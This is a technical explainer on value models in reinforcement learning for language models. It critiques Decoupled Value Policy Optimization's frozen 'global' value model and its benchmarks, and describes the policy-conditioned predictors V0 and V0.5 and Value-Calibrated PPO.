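Under a strong penalty, the estimate needs few samples because a rare success adds almost nothing to the soft value, since the policy would have to diverge too far to make it common. The number of samples needed peaks near $\eta = 0.1$, then falls as the penalty weakens, because the soft value approaches 1 for any positive $p$ and the exact frequency matters less. But the formula assumes that the sample contains successes, and it becomes misleading when $\eta$ is very small. At $\eta = 0.01$ it gives about 1,000 samples, but a sample of that size contains no success 37% of the time, which makes the estimate 0 when the true value is 0.93. Any weak penalty therefore requires at least about 3,000 samples.

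The theoretical guarantees have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues prove that Q♯ approaches the optimal policy if its value model can represent the true reward distribution. For right-or-wrong rewards, the main error term grows with the square root of $(1-p)/p$, a ratio that is 1 when $p = 0.5$ and 999 when $p = 0.001$. The error term is also proportional to the number of possible actions, which is in the tens of thousands when each action is a single token. To keep one error term in the A\*-PO guarantee from growing, the number of reference answers must grow with the square of the smaller of $e^{1/\eta}-1$ and $1/p$. At $p = 0.001$, moving from $\eta = 0.5$ to $\eta = 0.1$ multiplies that number by about 24,000. These are upper limits on the error, so real training may need much less data.

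A value model generalises across similar prefixes, so it doesn't need thousands of samples at each one, but it still has to learn small differences in probability. If one token leads to success 0.2% of the time and another 0.1%, the optimal rule at $\eta = 0.1$ nearly doubles the odds of the first token relative to the second. It takes about 12,000 sampled answers per token for the difference between these rates to equal two standard errors. Controlled Decoding would change the odds by only 1%, so it gains little from the better token and loses little if the estimates are wrong.

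Sampling from an improved policy can reduce the number of answers needed to find a success. Suppose that success requires two good choices and the reference model makes each with probability 0.032, so it succeeds with probability 0.001. Once Q♯ has learned to make the first choice, the reference model succeeds from the resulting prefix 3.2% of the time, and about 94 samples will contain a success with 95% probability. But Q♯ must first find that choice, and the reference model succeeds from the prompt only 0.1% of the time. Iterative Value Refinement lets the steered model finish the answers too. If its first round has made the second choice reliable, answers from the prompt succeed 3.2% of the time in the next round.

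Brantley and colleagues also tried dropping the hardest prompts, those with no correct answer among eight samples. This reduced training time by 28% and slightly increased accuracy. A prompt with a success rate of 0.001 would almost always be dropped. None of these remedies is possible with a fixed preference dataset, because nobody generates further answers. With four to nine answers per prompt, as in the InstructGPT data, fewer than 1% of prompts with that success rate would have even one recorded success.

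## Decoupled Value Policy Optimization and its claim of a global value model

Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO) is for developers who have a fixed set of rated answers and want to train a language model without refitting a critic as they go. Huang, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Lean and Mean* in February 2025 and later revised the paper for ICLR 2026 as *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*. DVPO fits a value model to the data that would normally train a reward model, freezes it, and uses it in place of both the reward model and the critic in PPO. Huang and colleagues call the frozen model a global value model and a "universal critic". But the loss trains it to estimate value under the models that generated the data, and the language model being trained is usually a different one.

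### From rated answers to a frozen critic

In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues split UltraFeedback, using 30% to fine-tune a base model, 50% to train the value model, and 20% for reinforcement learning. The value model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. They train it with low-rank adapters, which add a small set of weights and leave the original ones unchanged.

Each training answer has a numerical score, or a label of plus or minus one if the developer has only pairs. The last token receives this number as its reward, and all earlier tokens receive 0. Training minimises the average of

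$$\Big(r_t + \gamma\, Q(\tau, s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - Q(\tau, s_t, a_t)\Big)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is a sample of a policy's behaviour and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. The token $a_{t+1}$ is the next one in the recorded answer, so this is the SARSA target from the two-token example. Leaving $\tau$ aside, it leads to $Q^\mu$, the expected score if UltraFeedback's writers finish the answer. A discount below 1 would also shrink the values of prefixes far from the end: at $\gamma = 0.99$, a score 300 tokens away counts for only 5% of its size. The calculations below use $\gamma = 1$.

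If most recorded answers are good, training can push all the predictions to high values. Huang and colleagues therefore normalise the predictions by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation, which gives $\widetilde Q$.

The fine-tuned model then writes answers to prompts from the last part of the data. The frozen value model assigns a number to every token of each answer, and PPO's clipped update uses that number directly as the token's advantage:

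$$\hat A_t = \widetilde Q(\tau, s_t, a_t).$$

These new answers receive no human labels or reward model scores. A KL penalty with an initial coefficient of 0.2 keeps the policy close to its starting point. The current policy writes the prefixes in this stage, but their values come from the models that wrote the UltraFeedback answers.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the token values with a trick question that calls Beijing an island and asks whether it is in Asia. In the correct answer, "not" in "not an island" has a value of 0.21. In the wrong answer, "is" has −0.62 and "an" has −0.48. They interpret these numbers as each token's contribution to a right or wrong answer. However, a $Q$ value predicts how the whole answer will turn out, so a low value at one token may be entirely due to the tokens before it. Since $Q$ for "is" equals $V$ at the prefix before "an", "an" has a positive advantage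 of 0.14 by these numbers, even though its value is negative.

### What the behaviour sample is for

The symbol $\tau$ stands for a set of questions with a policy's answers to them, typically unrelated to the answer under evaluation. It is meant to show the value model which policy is writing that answer, so that $Q(\tau,s,a)$ can predict how that policy would finish. In the earlier example with two writers, the value model could give the first token A a value of 1 if $\tau$ came from the strong model and 0 if it came from the weak one. Without $\tau$, it can only give the pooled value of 0.1.

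If this worked, it would remove much of the difficulty with frozen critics, but the training details make that doubtful. Huang and colleagues train the value model on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the policy's answers can also be 1,024 tokens long, so a long answer could leave no space for a sample. In the revised paper, they describe a training instance as a prompt, a response and a reward, without $\tau$.

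The first version also allows $\tau$ and the answer under evaluation to be the same question-answer pair. If $\tau$ then contains the finished answer, the best prediction at every prefix is that answer's final score, because the value model's input already includes the ending. A value model used this way during policy training would give every token of an answer the same advantage, which Huang and colleagues criticise in methods without a critic. If $\tau$ contains only the prompt and the tokens written so far, it adds nothing to $s$, and the result is $Q^\mu$ again. The design works as intended only if $\tau$ contains samples of the same writer's answers to other prompts.

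Even with such samples, the value model would not have been trained on the current policy, so it would have to infer that policy's success rate from the writers in its training data. The sample would also need replacing as the policy changed, because one taken at the start would describe only the starting model.

In the theoretical analysis of *Lean and Mean*, Huang and colleagues drop $\tau$ to simplify a proof, saying they merge it into the state. In the revised analysis they call the value model "policy-agnostic", although the method section presents it as conditioned on the policy. If two policies would finish the same prefix differently, a policy-conditioned model should give them different values, whereas a policy-agnostic model gives them the same value.

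### What "global" could mean

In the weakest sense, a global value model is one network that developers can use with many policies. DVPO's value model fits this definition, but so does any critic, since it can take text from any source as input. Huang and colleagues argue that training on answers from different models prepares the value model to guide different policies. Their experiments don't test this directly, because they start each value model from a copy of the language model it will later train. A direct test would freeze one value model and use it to train several unrelated language models.

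A frozen model that ignores $\tau$ gives each prefix one number, which cannot be correct for policies that continue the prefix differently. The model is therefore not "global" in another possible sense of the word, that its values are correct for every policy. After the token A in the two-token example, $\mu$ earns 0.1 on average and a policy that has learned the good ending earns 1, so any single number is wrong by at least 0.45 for one of them.

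"Global" could also mean accurate on all prefixes, including those that no recorded answer contains. Such accuracy depends on which prefixes the data covers, and would be in doubt even if the value model were only meant to predict how $\mu$ continues. Huang and colleagues test the value model on held-out answers from the dataset it was trained on, which gives little evidence about its accuracy on prefixes that only a much-changed policy would write.

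Finally, in the revised abstract, Huang and colleagues define the value as "how promising the partial answer is if it were continued to completion", without saying who continues it. Under the loss, the writers of the data do. The loss contains neither a maximum over continuations nor the exponential average that gives the KL-regularised optimum, so the learned value can be optimal only where those writers already continued optimally, although a reader might take "global" to mean optimal.

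### The argument that a reward model and a value model are equivalent

Huang and colleagues justify freezing the value model by arguing that the reward model cannot improve during policy training, because nobody supplies new judgements after the annotators finish. They conclude that learning a critic at that stage is redundant, and that a developer may as well train the value model directly on the same data.

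Each batch of new answers helps PPO's critic learn how well the current policy's answers score under the fixed reward model, though the critic learns nothing more about people's preferences. The argument treats values, like rewards, as independent of the policy, which is true for complete answers but not for prefixes.

The formal version is a theorem in *Lean and Mean*. It makes three assumptions:

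- The reward model's error is at most $\varepsilon_R$ on the distribution of the offline data.
- The value model is within $\varepsilon_Q$ of $Q^\pi$ on the same distribution.
- Nobody can obtain further true rewards to update either model.

Decoupled Value Policy Optimization concludes that policy updates based on the two models differ by a bounded amount, and that this difference goes to zero as both errors do.

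The theorem depends mainly on its assumption about $Q^\pi$. Here $\pi$ is the policy whose updates the theorem compares, so the theorem assumes that the frozen value model already accurately estimates the value of an answer when the policy in training finishes it. Whether a model fitted to other writers' answers can do this is the point in dispute. Training also produces a series of policies. If one frozen function is within $\varepsilon_Q$ of the values of both the first and the last, their values can differ by at most $2\varepsilon_Q$, and the policy can hardly have learned to finish any prefix better. Merging $\tau$ into the state avoids this only if $\tau$ identifies each new policy correctly and the value model has learned to use $\tau$ to estimate that policy's values.

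The proof derives each model from the other. Given a reward model, a developer can calculate $Q^\pi$ for any policy $\pi$ by working back from the rewards and averaging over $\pi$'s next tokens. In the other direction, the reward for a token is its value minus the average value of the next token:

$$r(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

Both calculations are correct if they use the right $\pi$. In the two-token example, combining $Q^\mu$ with $\mu$'s probabilities gives a reward of $0.1 - 0.1 = 0$ for writing A, which is right. Suppose instead that the policy always writes the good ending after A, and the developer uses $Q^\mu$ as if it were that policy's value. The implied reward for writing A is then $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$, and the good ending adds 1, so the best answer earns 0.1 in total instead of 1. An update based on $Q^\mu$ is correct for this altered task,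 in which the safe answer beginning with B is better because it is worth 0.5.

The two models may therefore contain the same information but affect PPO differently. In text generation, a developer can recover the reward from the value model without knowing $\mu$, because the answer is complete at the last token and the model's output there estimates the reward for the whole answer. The developer could use only this last output and run ordinary PPO with a critic that follows the policy. DVPO instead uses the frozen outputs at every token, and the earlier ones depend on $\mu$.

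Coverage also limits the theorem. The error bounds apply to the distribution of the offline data, and the proof requires the policy to stay within the data's support, meaning answers that have some chance of appearing there. But an answer within the support can still be extremely rare. If a new policy gives each of an answer's 100 tokens 1.1 times the probability that $\mu$ gives it, the new policy writes that answer about 13,800 times as often. An error that barely affects the average over $\mu$'s answers can then dominate the new policy's training. Huang and colleagues say only that the bound is a bounded function, so the proof gives no way to work out how much accuracy is enough.

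### Errors in a baseline and errors in an advantage

How much harm an outdated value does depends on what the algorithm uses it for. The policy gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to increase the expected reward, is

$$\nabla J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

We can subtract any number $b(s_t)$ from $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$, as long as it depends only on the prefix and not on the token chosen there. Such a number is called a baseline. Its average contribution at a prefix $s$ is

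$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\, b(s) = b(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The last step holds because the next-token probabilities always sum to 1. Even a badly wrong baseline therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as with the prompt values in A\*-PO, but it makes individual gradient estimates noisier.

Suppose the current policy chooses A and B half the time each and, after A, now writes the good ending 90% of the time. Under this policy, A is worth 0.9 and B 0.5, so training should make A more likely. The value of the prompt is 0.7 under the current policy and 0.3 under $\mu$. If the algorithm subtracts the outdated 0.3 from the actual final rewards, A still leads B by 0.4 on average. However, the variance of a gradient estimate from one answer is about 4.6 times as high as it would be with 0.7, so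 the algorithm needs about 4.6 times as many answers for the same precision.

If the algorithm instead uses $Q^\mu$ as the advantage, A gets 0.1 and B gets 0.5. The expected gradient now has the same size but the opposite sign, so training makes A less likely. Sampling more answers from the policy would only make the estimate of this wrong direction more precise.

DVPO uses its value model's output, $Q^\mu(s,a)$, as the advantage without subtracting $V^\mu(s)$. The proof shows that this omission makes no difference on average. It can matter somewhat in the actual updates, because Huang and colleagues make four passes over each batch of answers and PPO's clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently. The larger risk remains that $Q^\mu$ ranks the tokens at a prefix wrongly for the current policy.

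Zhang, Yao and colleagues, in *$V_0$* (2026), propose a value model that predicts how well any given language model will do on a prompt before it has written anything. If a developer used such a prediction as a baseline for whole answers, its errors would be of the less harmful kind. An ordinary PPO critic often falls between the two uses. Many implementations estimate the advantage as a weighted sum of later changes in the critic's prediction:

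$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k \big[V(s_{t+k+1}) - V(s_{t+k})\big],$$

where $V$ for the finished answer is its actual reward and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ all the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving $R - V(s_t)$, and the critic is only a baseline. At $\lambda = 0$ only the first change remains. With $V^\mu$ as the critic, that is $Q^\mu - V^\mu$, which matches DVPO's advantage up to a baseline. The one exception is the last token, where PPO uses a reward and DVPO uses its value model's prediction of one.

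With $V^\mu$ as a frozen critic, the average estimate for A in the example is $-0.2 + 0.8\lambda$ and the estimate for B is 0.2, so any $\lambda$ above 0.5 makes A more likely, as it should. Longer answers need a $\lambda$ closer to 1, because at $\lambda = 0.95$ a change in the prediction 50 tokens later has a weight of only about 8%. PPO reduces the resulting error by refitting the critic to the current policy, but with a frozen critic used at every token, the error lasts for the whole run.

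### Where an ideal version of DVPO would settle

Neither version of the paper specifies which policy DVPO would reach with unlimited training, but a short derivation gives it for an idealised case. Assume that the value model equals $Q^\mu$ exactly, that $\tau$ has no effect, and that the policy can choose its probabilities freely at every prefix. Assume also a fixed $\eta$, no clipping, and a KL penalty that charges each token only for its own divergence from the reference policy. At a prefix $s$ that the policy reaches, the expected update is then proportional to

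$$\sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s)\left[Q^\mu(s,a) - \eta \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right].$$

Training stops changing the policy when this is zero for every possible change in the probabilities. Since the changes always sum to zero, this happens when the bracket has the same value for every token. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^\mu(s,a)/\eta}}{\sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a' \mid s)\, e^{Q^\mu(s,a')/\eta}}.$$

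This is the same token-sampling rule that the steering methods use, but trained into the language model's weights. DVPO makes many gradient updates, but they all use the same value function, so together they amount to one-step improvement. The updates never take into account that the policy has become better at finishing its answers.

The normalisation changes the effective strength of the penalty. Subtracting the mean has no effect on the rule, because the mean is the same for every token. Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ rescales the differences between tokens, which has the same effect as replacing $\eta$ with $\eta\sigma$. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, a nominal $\eta$ of 0.2 is equivalent to 0.04 on the original score scale.

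In the steering methods, the values came from the reference model, so $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ were the same. In that case the rule can't reduce the expected reward. At every prefix it shifts probability towards tokens with a higher $Q^\mu$, so the new policy's average advantage over $\mu$ is never negative. By the performance difference lemma, these advantages add up to the total gain.

This guarantee fails if other models wrote the data. Suppose the reference model starts with A half the time and then writes the good ending 60% of the time, whereas the models that wrote the data did so only 10% of the time. Before training, the reference model's expected reward is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.55$. DVPO with $\eta = 0.1$ would reduce the probability of A to 1.8%, because answers in the data that started with A usually ended badly. The expected reward would fall to 0.51, and the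 policy would also have moved away from the reference. A developer who trains a strong language model on answers from weaker ones risks a similar drop in reward, although the last token of every answer would still improve.

The result also depends on how DVPO handles the KL penalty. Standard PPO subtracts the penalties on later tokens from a token's return, as well as its own. If DVPO did this in the original example, where $\mu$ is the reference policy, making the good ending nearly certain after A would subtract 0.23 from A's return, but A's frozen value would not rise to reflect the improvement. A's net value would be −0.13, and its probability would fall to 0.2%.

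### Benchmark results

In practice, DVPO does about as well as PPO. Huang and colleagues used DVPO to train Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, and compared them with PPO-trained models and with the supervised models both methods started from. They used three common tests of instruction following, all judged by language models. MT-Bench scores 80 conversations from 1 to 10, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval give the percentage of answers that the judge prefers to those of a fixed model.

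| Test and model size | Supervised | PPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, 8B | 4.87 | 4.98 | 5.01 |
| Arena-Hard, 8B | 10.3 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, 8B | 9.79 | 11.14 | 11.33 |
| MT-Bench, 3B | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.73 |
| Arena-Hard, 3B | 10.4 | 13.5 | 15.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, 3B | 8.19 | 11.54 | 12.33 |

DVPO scored highest on every test at both sizes, but most of its leads over PPO are tiny. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so chance alone moves a win rate of about 12% by roughly 1.4 points. The larger model's 0.1-point lead is negligible, and the smaller model's 1.6-point lead could easily be luck. PPO also gained little over the supervised models, so these runs don't show whether a frozen value model could match a well-trained critic over a long run with large gains.

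The theory suggests why a frozen value model might do well here. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the starting model on another part of UltraFeedback, so it probably already wrote somewhat like the models whose value function would later be used to train it. If neither method then moved the policy far, the value of a prefix under the current policy would stay fairly close to its value under $\mu$. With a strong KL penalty, the one-step rule is also close to the KL-regularised optimum.

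In a second set of experiments, Huang and colleagues started from Mistral 7B Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. They compared DVPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a reward model or critic, and with ReMax, a reinforcement learning method that gives every token of an answer the same reward.

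| Test | Mistral 7B Instruct | ReMax | DPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6.60 | 6.67 | 6.30 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 21.9 | 16.3 | 24.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 17.11 | 20.55 | 26.80 | 27.43 |

These gains over the starting model are much larger. DVPO clearly beat DPO on Arena-Hard and ReMax on AlpacaEval, but it only narrowly beat the better rival on each test. The comparison doesn't include a PPO run, so it can't show how much a critic that follows the policy would have added.

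The value model in these experiments learned from scores by UltraRM, an existing 13-billion-parameter reward model, so DVPO needed a reward model to prepare the data, though not during policy training. If UltraRM scored Mistral's own answers, the frozen value model would estimate the reference model's value and fit the policy well at the start of training. If UltraRM scored answers from the other models in UltraFeedback, the value model would estimate the value of those models instead.

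Huang and colleagues attribute DVPO's lead over ReMax to its token-level feedback. That is plausible, but the ReMax model was a published one from a separate training run, so other differences could explain the lead. A cleaner control would isolate the effect of the prefix values by using the same frozen value model twice, once with its output at every token and once with only its last output as the reward for the whole answer.

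### Savings in memory and time

DVPO keeps three models in memory instead of PPO's four, because it has no separate reward model, and it trains only the policy, whereas PPO also trains the critic. Huang and colleagues measured the difference on eight A100 processors:

| Model | Memory per processor | Time per step | Steps to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 8B | 79.0 GB | 70 s | 1,250 |
| DVPO, 8B | 60.5 GB | 48 s | 810 |
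| PPO, 3B | 41.4 GB | 23 s | 600 |
| DVPO, 3B | 27.5 GB | 13 s | 450 |

According to these figures, DVPO needs 23% less memory than PPO for the larger model and 34% less for the smaller one, while the abstract of *Lean and Mean* reports a 40% saving. The time saved over the whole run is larger than the abstract's 35%. Multiplying the time per step by the number of steps gives 24.3 hours for PPO and 10.8 hours for DVPO with the larger model, and 3.8 hours for PPO and 1.6 hours for DVPO with the smaller one.

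The saving per step follows from DVPO's design, whatever the value model estimates. The smaller number of steps is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the pretrained value model, which gives useful feedback on tokens from the first step, while PPO's critic still has to learn. But a policy also tends to converge sooner when its target is fixed, even if that target is wrong. The benchmark scores are better evidence that DVPO converged to a reasonable policy in these runs.

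### What the ranking test measures

Huang and colleagues also tested the value model directly by checking whether it gave higher values to the better of two held-out answers to the same prompt. In *Lean and Mean*, the value model based on Mistral ranked 64.5% of pairs correctly when each answer was scored by the average of its token values. Scoring by other summaries, such as the lowest or highest few per cent of an answer's token values, ranked 56% to 61% of pairs correctly.

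A ranking test of this kind can't identify whose value a model has learned. In the two-token example, we can average the values of an answer's two tokens under $\mu$ and under a policy that writes the good ending 90% of the time:

| Answer | True reward | Average of $Q^\mu$ | Average for the improved policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, good ending | 1 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, bad ending | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

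Both value functions rank all three answers correctly and would score 100%, even though $Q^\mu$ is higher for B than for A at the first token and the improved policy's value is higher for A. The outcome is known by the last token, and in this example that token's value is enough to correct the average even when the first token's value would give the wrong ranking. The optimal values do slightly worse on the same test because their averages for B and for A with the bad ending tie at 0.5.

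To test whether a critic serves its purpose, a developer would have the current policy complete each prefix many times and compare the average reward with the critic's prediction. Shan and colleagues used such averages to measure true values. For DVPO, the developer would have to repeat the test as the policy changes, since good predictions for the starting model wouldn't show that the frozen values still fit at the end. The test would also need to include different next tokens after the same prefix, because the policy update depends on how the value model ranks them.

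### Refreshing the value model

In the first version of the paper, Huang and colleagues name more accurate value predictions as the aim of future work. More data from the same writers would bring the value model closer to $Q^\mu$, but would not change the difference between $Q^\mu$ and the current policy's value. In the revised version, they propose refreshing the value model, which could bring it closer to the current policy's value if the refresh uses that policy's answers. Retraining on the original dataset would only produce $Q^\mu$ again.

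A developer could score new answers without human raters, because the frozen value model's output at the last token already estimates the reward of a complete answer. The developer would let the policy write new answers, score them with that output, and refit the values of their prefixes. This is essentially the second round of Iterative Value Refinement, with the frozen model supplying the scores. It too works only if the policy still writes openings like A often enough for some of the new answers to contain them. As with any reward model, the scores may be wrong for answers unlike those in the training data.

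Refreshing the value model less often preserves more of DVPO's saving but lets the values become more outdated. A developer who refreshed it after every batch would again be training a critic alongside the policy, which is PPO with a pretrained critic. This would require four models in memory: the policy, the critic, a frozen copy of the critic for scoring, and a reference model for the penalty.

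## Critics that are told which policy they are judging: V0 and GenAC

A developer can give a value model a description of the policy, so that the same weights give different values for different policies and the model doesn't have to be refitted whenever the policy changes. DVPO's $\tau$ was meant to do this with samples of a policy's answers. Two value models from 2026 use the policy's recent results instead. V0 receives a list of prompts that the policy recently got right or wrong, and GenAC receives the policy's recent average reward along with its size.

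### A policy described by its record

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V0*, train one model to predict whether any given language model will solve a prompt. The name refers to state zero, the prompt before the answer has begun. Besides the new prompt $x$, the input contains a record of the policy,

$$C_\pi = \{(x_1, r_1), \dots, (x_N, r_N)\}, \qquad N = 256,$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt that $\pi$ has attempted and $r_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The output estimates $V^\pi(x)$, the probability that $\pi$ will succeed on $x$. When the policy changes, the developer replaces the record and leaves V0's weights alone. GRPO training produces the new results anyway, because it scores several answers to every prompt.

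A frozen embedding model first turns each prompt into 1,024 numbers. A small trained adapter network converts these into 168 features of six numbers each, which are meant to capture aspects of difficulty such as the amount of arithmetic. The features then go to TabPFN, a network pretrained to predict one column of a small table from the others. Its table has a row for each prompt in the record, with the prompt's features and known result, plus a row for the new prompt with the result missing. TabPFN infers from the table how the features relate to this policy's success. If a policy usually fails at geometry, V0 can predict failure on a new geometry problem even when no problem in the record closely resembles it.

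### The shortcut of judging only overall strength

V0's training data come from policies of very different ability, so the average success rate in a policy's record is a good predictor of whether it will solve a new prompt. Suppose half the data come from a policy that solves 90% of prompts and half from one that solves 10%. A model that always predicts 0.5 has a cross-entropy loss of 1 bit per prompt. Predicting each policy's average reduces the loss to 0.47 bits without using the new prompt.

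Zhang and colleagues describe the problem with the chain rule for mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(Y; X, C) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X \mid C).$$

Here $Y$ is the result, $X$ the prompt and $C$ the record. The first term on the right is the information the record alone gives about $Y$, and the second is what the prompt adds once the policy is known. Cross-entropy training can lower the loss a lot by learning the first term, which is easy, while learning little of the second.

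To counter this, they add a ranking loss on pairs of prompts with the same record, where the policy solved $x_w$ and failed on $x_l$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x_w, C) - s(x_l, C)\big).$$

The score $s$ is the log-odds of V0's prediction. A model that estimates only the policy's strength gives both prompts the same score, so it can't reduce this loss. Because this is a Bradley-Terry loss, it leaves a constant undetermined for each policy, just as a reward model's loss does for each prompt. The full objective therefore includes cross-entropy to fix the level of the predictions, with a weight of 0.75 against 0.25 for the ranking loss.

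The main test measure is AUC, the chance that V0 gives a higher value to a prompt that the policy usually solves than to one that it usually fails. Guessing and the shortcut both score 0.5. In an ablation, cross-entropy alone reached 0.686, the ranking loss alone 0.578 and the combination 0.705. Cross-entropy training therefore learned a good deal about the prompts by itself, and adding the ranking loss improved the AUC modestly.

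### Following a policy through GRPO training

Zhang and colleagues trained three language models on mathematics problems with GRPO and saved about 247 versions of each. They estimated each version's true success rate on a prompt from ten attempts. During the first pass through the problems, the AUCs were:

| Source of the prediction | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | Qwen3, 4B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
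| V0 | 0.887 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| Value model retrained from scratch at every step | 0.769 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Ordinary value model, updated with the policy | 0.708 | 0.731 | 0.637 |
| Average result on similar past prompts | 0.692 | 0.652 | 0.683 |
| Fixed reward model | 0.540 | 0.613 | 0.659 |

V0's lead was smaller over the whole of training. For the 4B model, V0 averaged 0.904 and the ordinary value model averaged 0.898. By the end of training, the ordinary value model had seen the same problems several times.

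V0's training data also included many of the test prompts, paired with results from other versions of the policies. When Zhang and colleagues kept the test prompts out of all training data, V0's AUC fell to between 0.69 and 0.71, about half as far above chance as before. The ordinary value model's AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.56. V0 is therefore moderately useful on new prompts and much better on familiar ones, which is what a developer needs when training repeatedly on one problem set.

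The AUC also rose with the length of the record, from 0.538 with 32 past results to 0.589 with 128, 0.705 with 256 and 0.733 with 512. A longer record describes the policy better, but it also gives TabPFN more examples of which problems are hard for every policy. Giving V0 the record of a different policy on the same prompts would separate the two effects.

### Hard for a weak model or hard for a strong one

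The fixed reward model in the table, a 72-billion-parameter model for mathematics, gives a prompt the same score whichever policy will attempt it, so it can't show that a problem is hard for a weak model but easy for a strong one. Zhang and colleagues express the missing information as $I(Y; C \mid X)$, the information the record $C$ adds about the result $Y$ once the prompt $X$ is known. It is zero only if every policy has the same chance of success on each prompt.

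This argument doesn't fully explain the reward model's low AUC. The AUC compares prompts for one policy at a time, so a fixed score could still get a high AUC if the same prompts were hard for every policy. The reward model probably also did worse because it usually scores solutions, and here it was given prompts without solutions.

A second test directly requires information about the policy. The value model must pick which of two versions of a policy has the higher success rate on a given prompt. A fixed score gives both versions the same value, so it can do no better than guessing. V0 was right 88% to 96% of the time, and 80% to 90% on prompts kept out of training. But a model that used the shortcut could also do well here by picking the version that is stronger overall. A value model therefore needs good results on both tests to show that it uses both the policy and the prompt.

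### Using the prediction before and during training

The first application of V0 was to decide how many answers GRPO should sample for each prompt. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all the sampled answers are right or all are wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore maximise

$$B(1-p)\big[1-(1-p)^{B-1}\big],$$

the expected number of wrong answers among $B$ attempts, counting only groups that also contain a right one. V0 supplies the success probability $p$. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, accuracy was 41.0% with equal numbers of answers, 44.6% when $p$ came from the previous pass through the data and 50.2% when it came from V0. On the 500 MATH problems, the previous pass gave slightly better results than V0, 90.9% against 90.4%.

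A follow-up by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, uses the frozen prediction as a baseline, where errors do less harm than in an advantage. With rewards of $+1$ and $-1$, it combines V0's prediction $V$ with the mean reward $\bar v$ of $k$ new answers:

$$b = w\,\bar v + (1-w)\,V, \qquad w = \frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2 + 1/k}, \qquad \Delta^2 = \max\big(0, (\bar v - V)^2 - 1/k\big).$$

The quantity $\Delta^2$ estimates V0's squared error after allowing for chance. Suppose V0 predicts 0.2, which corresponds to a success rate of 60%. If two of four answers are right, their mean is 0. The difference from 0.2 is within the allowance for chance, so the baseline stays at 0.2. If all four are wrong, which would happen only 2.6% of the time at a 60% success rate, $w$ is 0.83 and the baseline drops to $-0.79$. The algorithm then samples more answers, up to 16.

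Zhang, Sun and colleagues report gains of more than 10% over GRPO on some of their six mathematics benchmarks. Even with the number of answers per prompt fixed at four or eight, the combined baseline did better than GRPO with 16 answers and the same total compute. Training failed to converge with one or two answers per prompt. The GRPO runs included a small KL penalty that the V0.5 runs lacked, so the baseline may not account for the whole difference.

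### Two models with the same half-written solution

V0 estimates values only for prompts, but Zhang and colleagues use a half-written solution to argue that a value model needs to know the policy. They cite DVPO as a method that may fail to distinguish policies that write similar prefixes. They support this with one example in their appendix, where the task is to find the smallest value of $|z-1-i|$, rounded to an integer, given that $z - 4/z$ is purely imaginary. A 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 4-billion-parameter model both derive, in nearly the same words, that $z$ lies on the imaginary axis or on a circle of radius 2 around the origin.

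The larger model then calculates that the point $1+i$ is inside the circle, at a distance of $\sqrt2$ from the centre. The shortest distance to the circle is $2-\sqrt2 \approx 0.59$, which rounds to 1. The smaller model switches to trigonometric substitution and makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shared prefix has a value near 1 for the larger model and near 0 for the smaller one. A value model given only the text would average these two values, as in the earlier example with two writers.

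The argument is sound, but these values are guesses. The case describes one continuation from each model, and measuring the values would take many continuations. The smaller model might also get the right answer for a bad reason, since the distance from $1+i$ to the imaginary axis is 1. The case counts against DVPO only if $\tau$ fails to identify the policy. Zhang and colleagues didn't include DVPO in their experiments, and V0 couldn't value this prefix either.

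### Starting from the right policy: VC-PPO

A less ambitious way to get values at every token is to fit the critic to the right policy before training starts and then keep updating it. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) developed this method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* for models that reason at length before answering. In their experiments, ordinary PPO made such models write shorter answers and get worse at mathematics.

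They trace the collapse to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score answers only at the last token, and it tended to give less complete prefixes lower scores. The score therefore rose as an answer got longer, and PPO credited the preceding tokens for each rise. Early tokens had more rises ahead of them, so they received larger advantages than late ones, which favoured short answers.

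VC-PPO's value pretraining removes this bias. A fixed copy of the starting policy answers the training prompts, and the critic trains on these answers until its error levels off, learning to predict the final reward from every prefix. The critic then estimates the starting policy's value. VC-PPO and DVPO both pretrain a critic by regression towards recorded outcomes, but VC-PPO's answers come from the policy it is about to train, and its critic continues to learn from new answers after every policy update.

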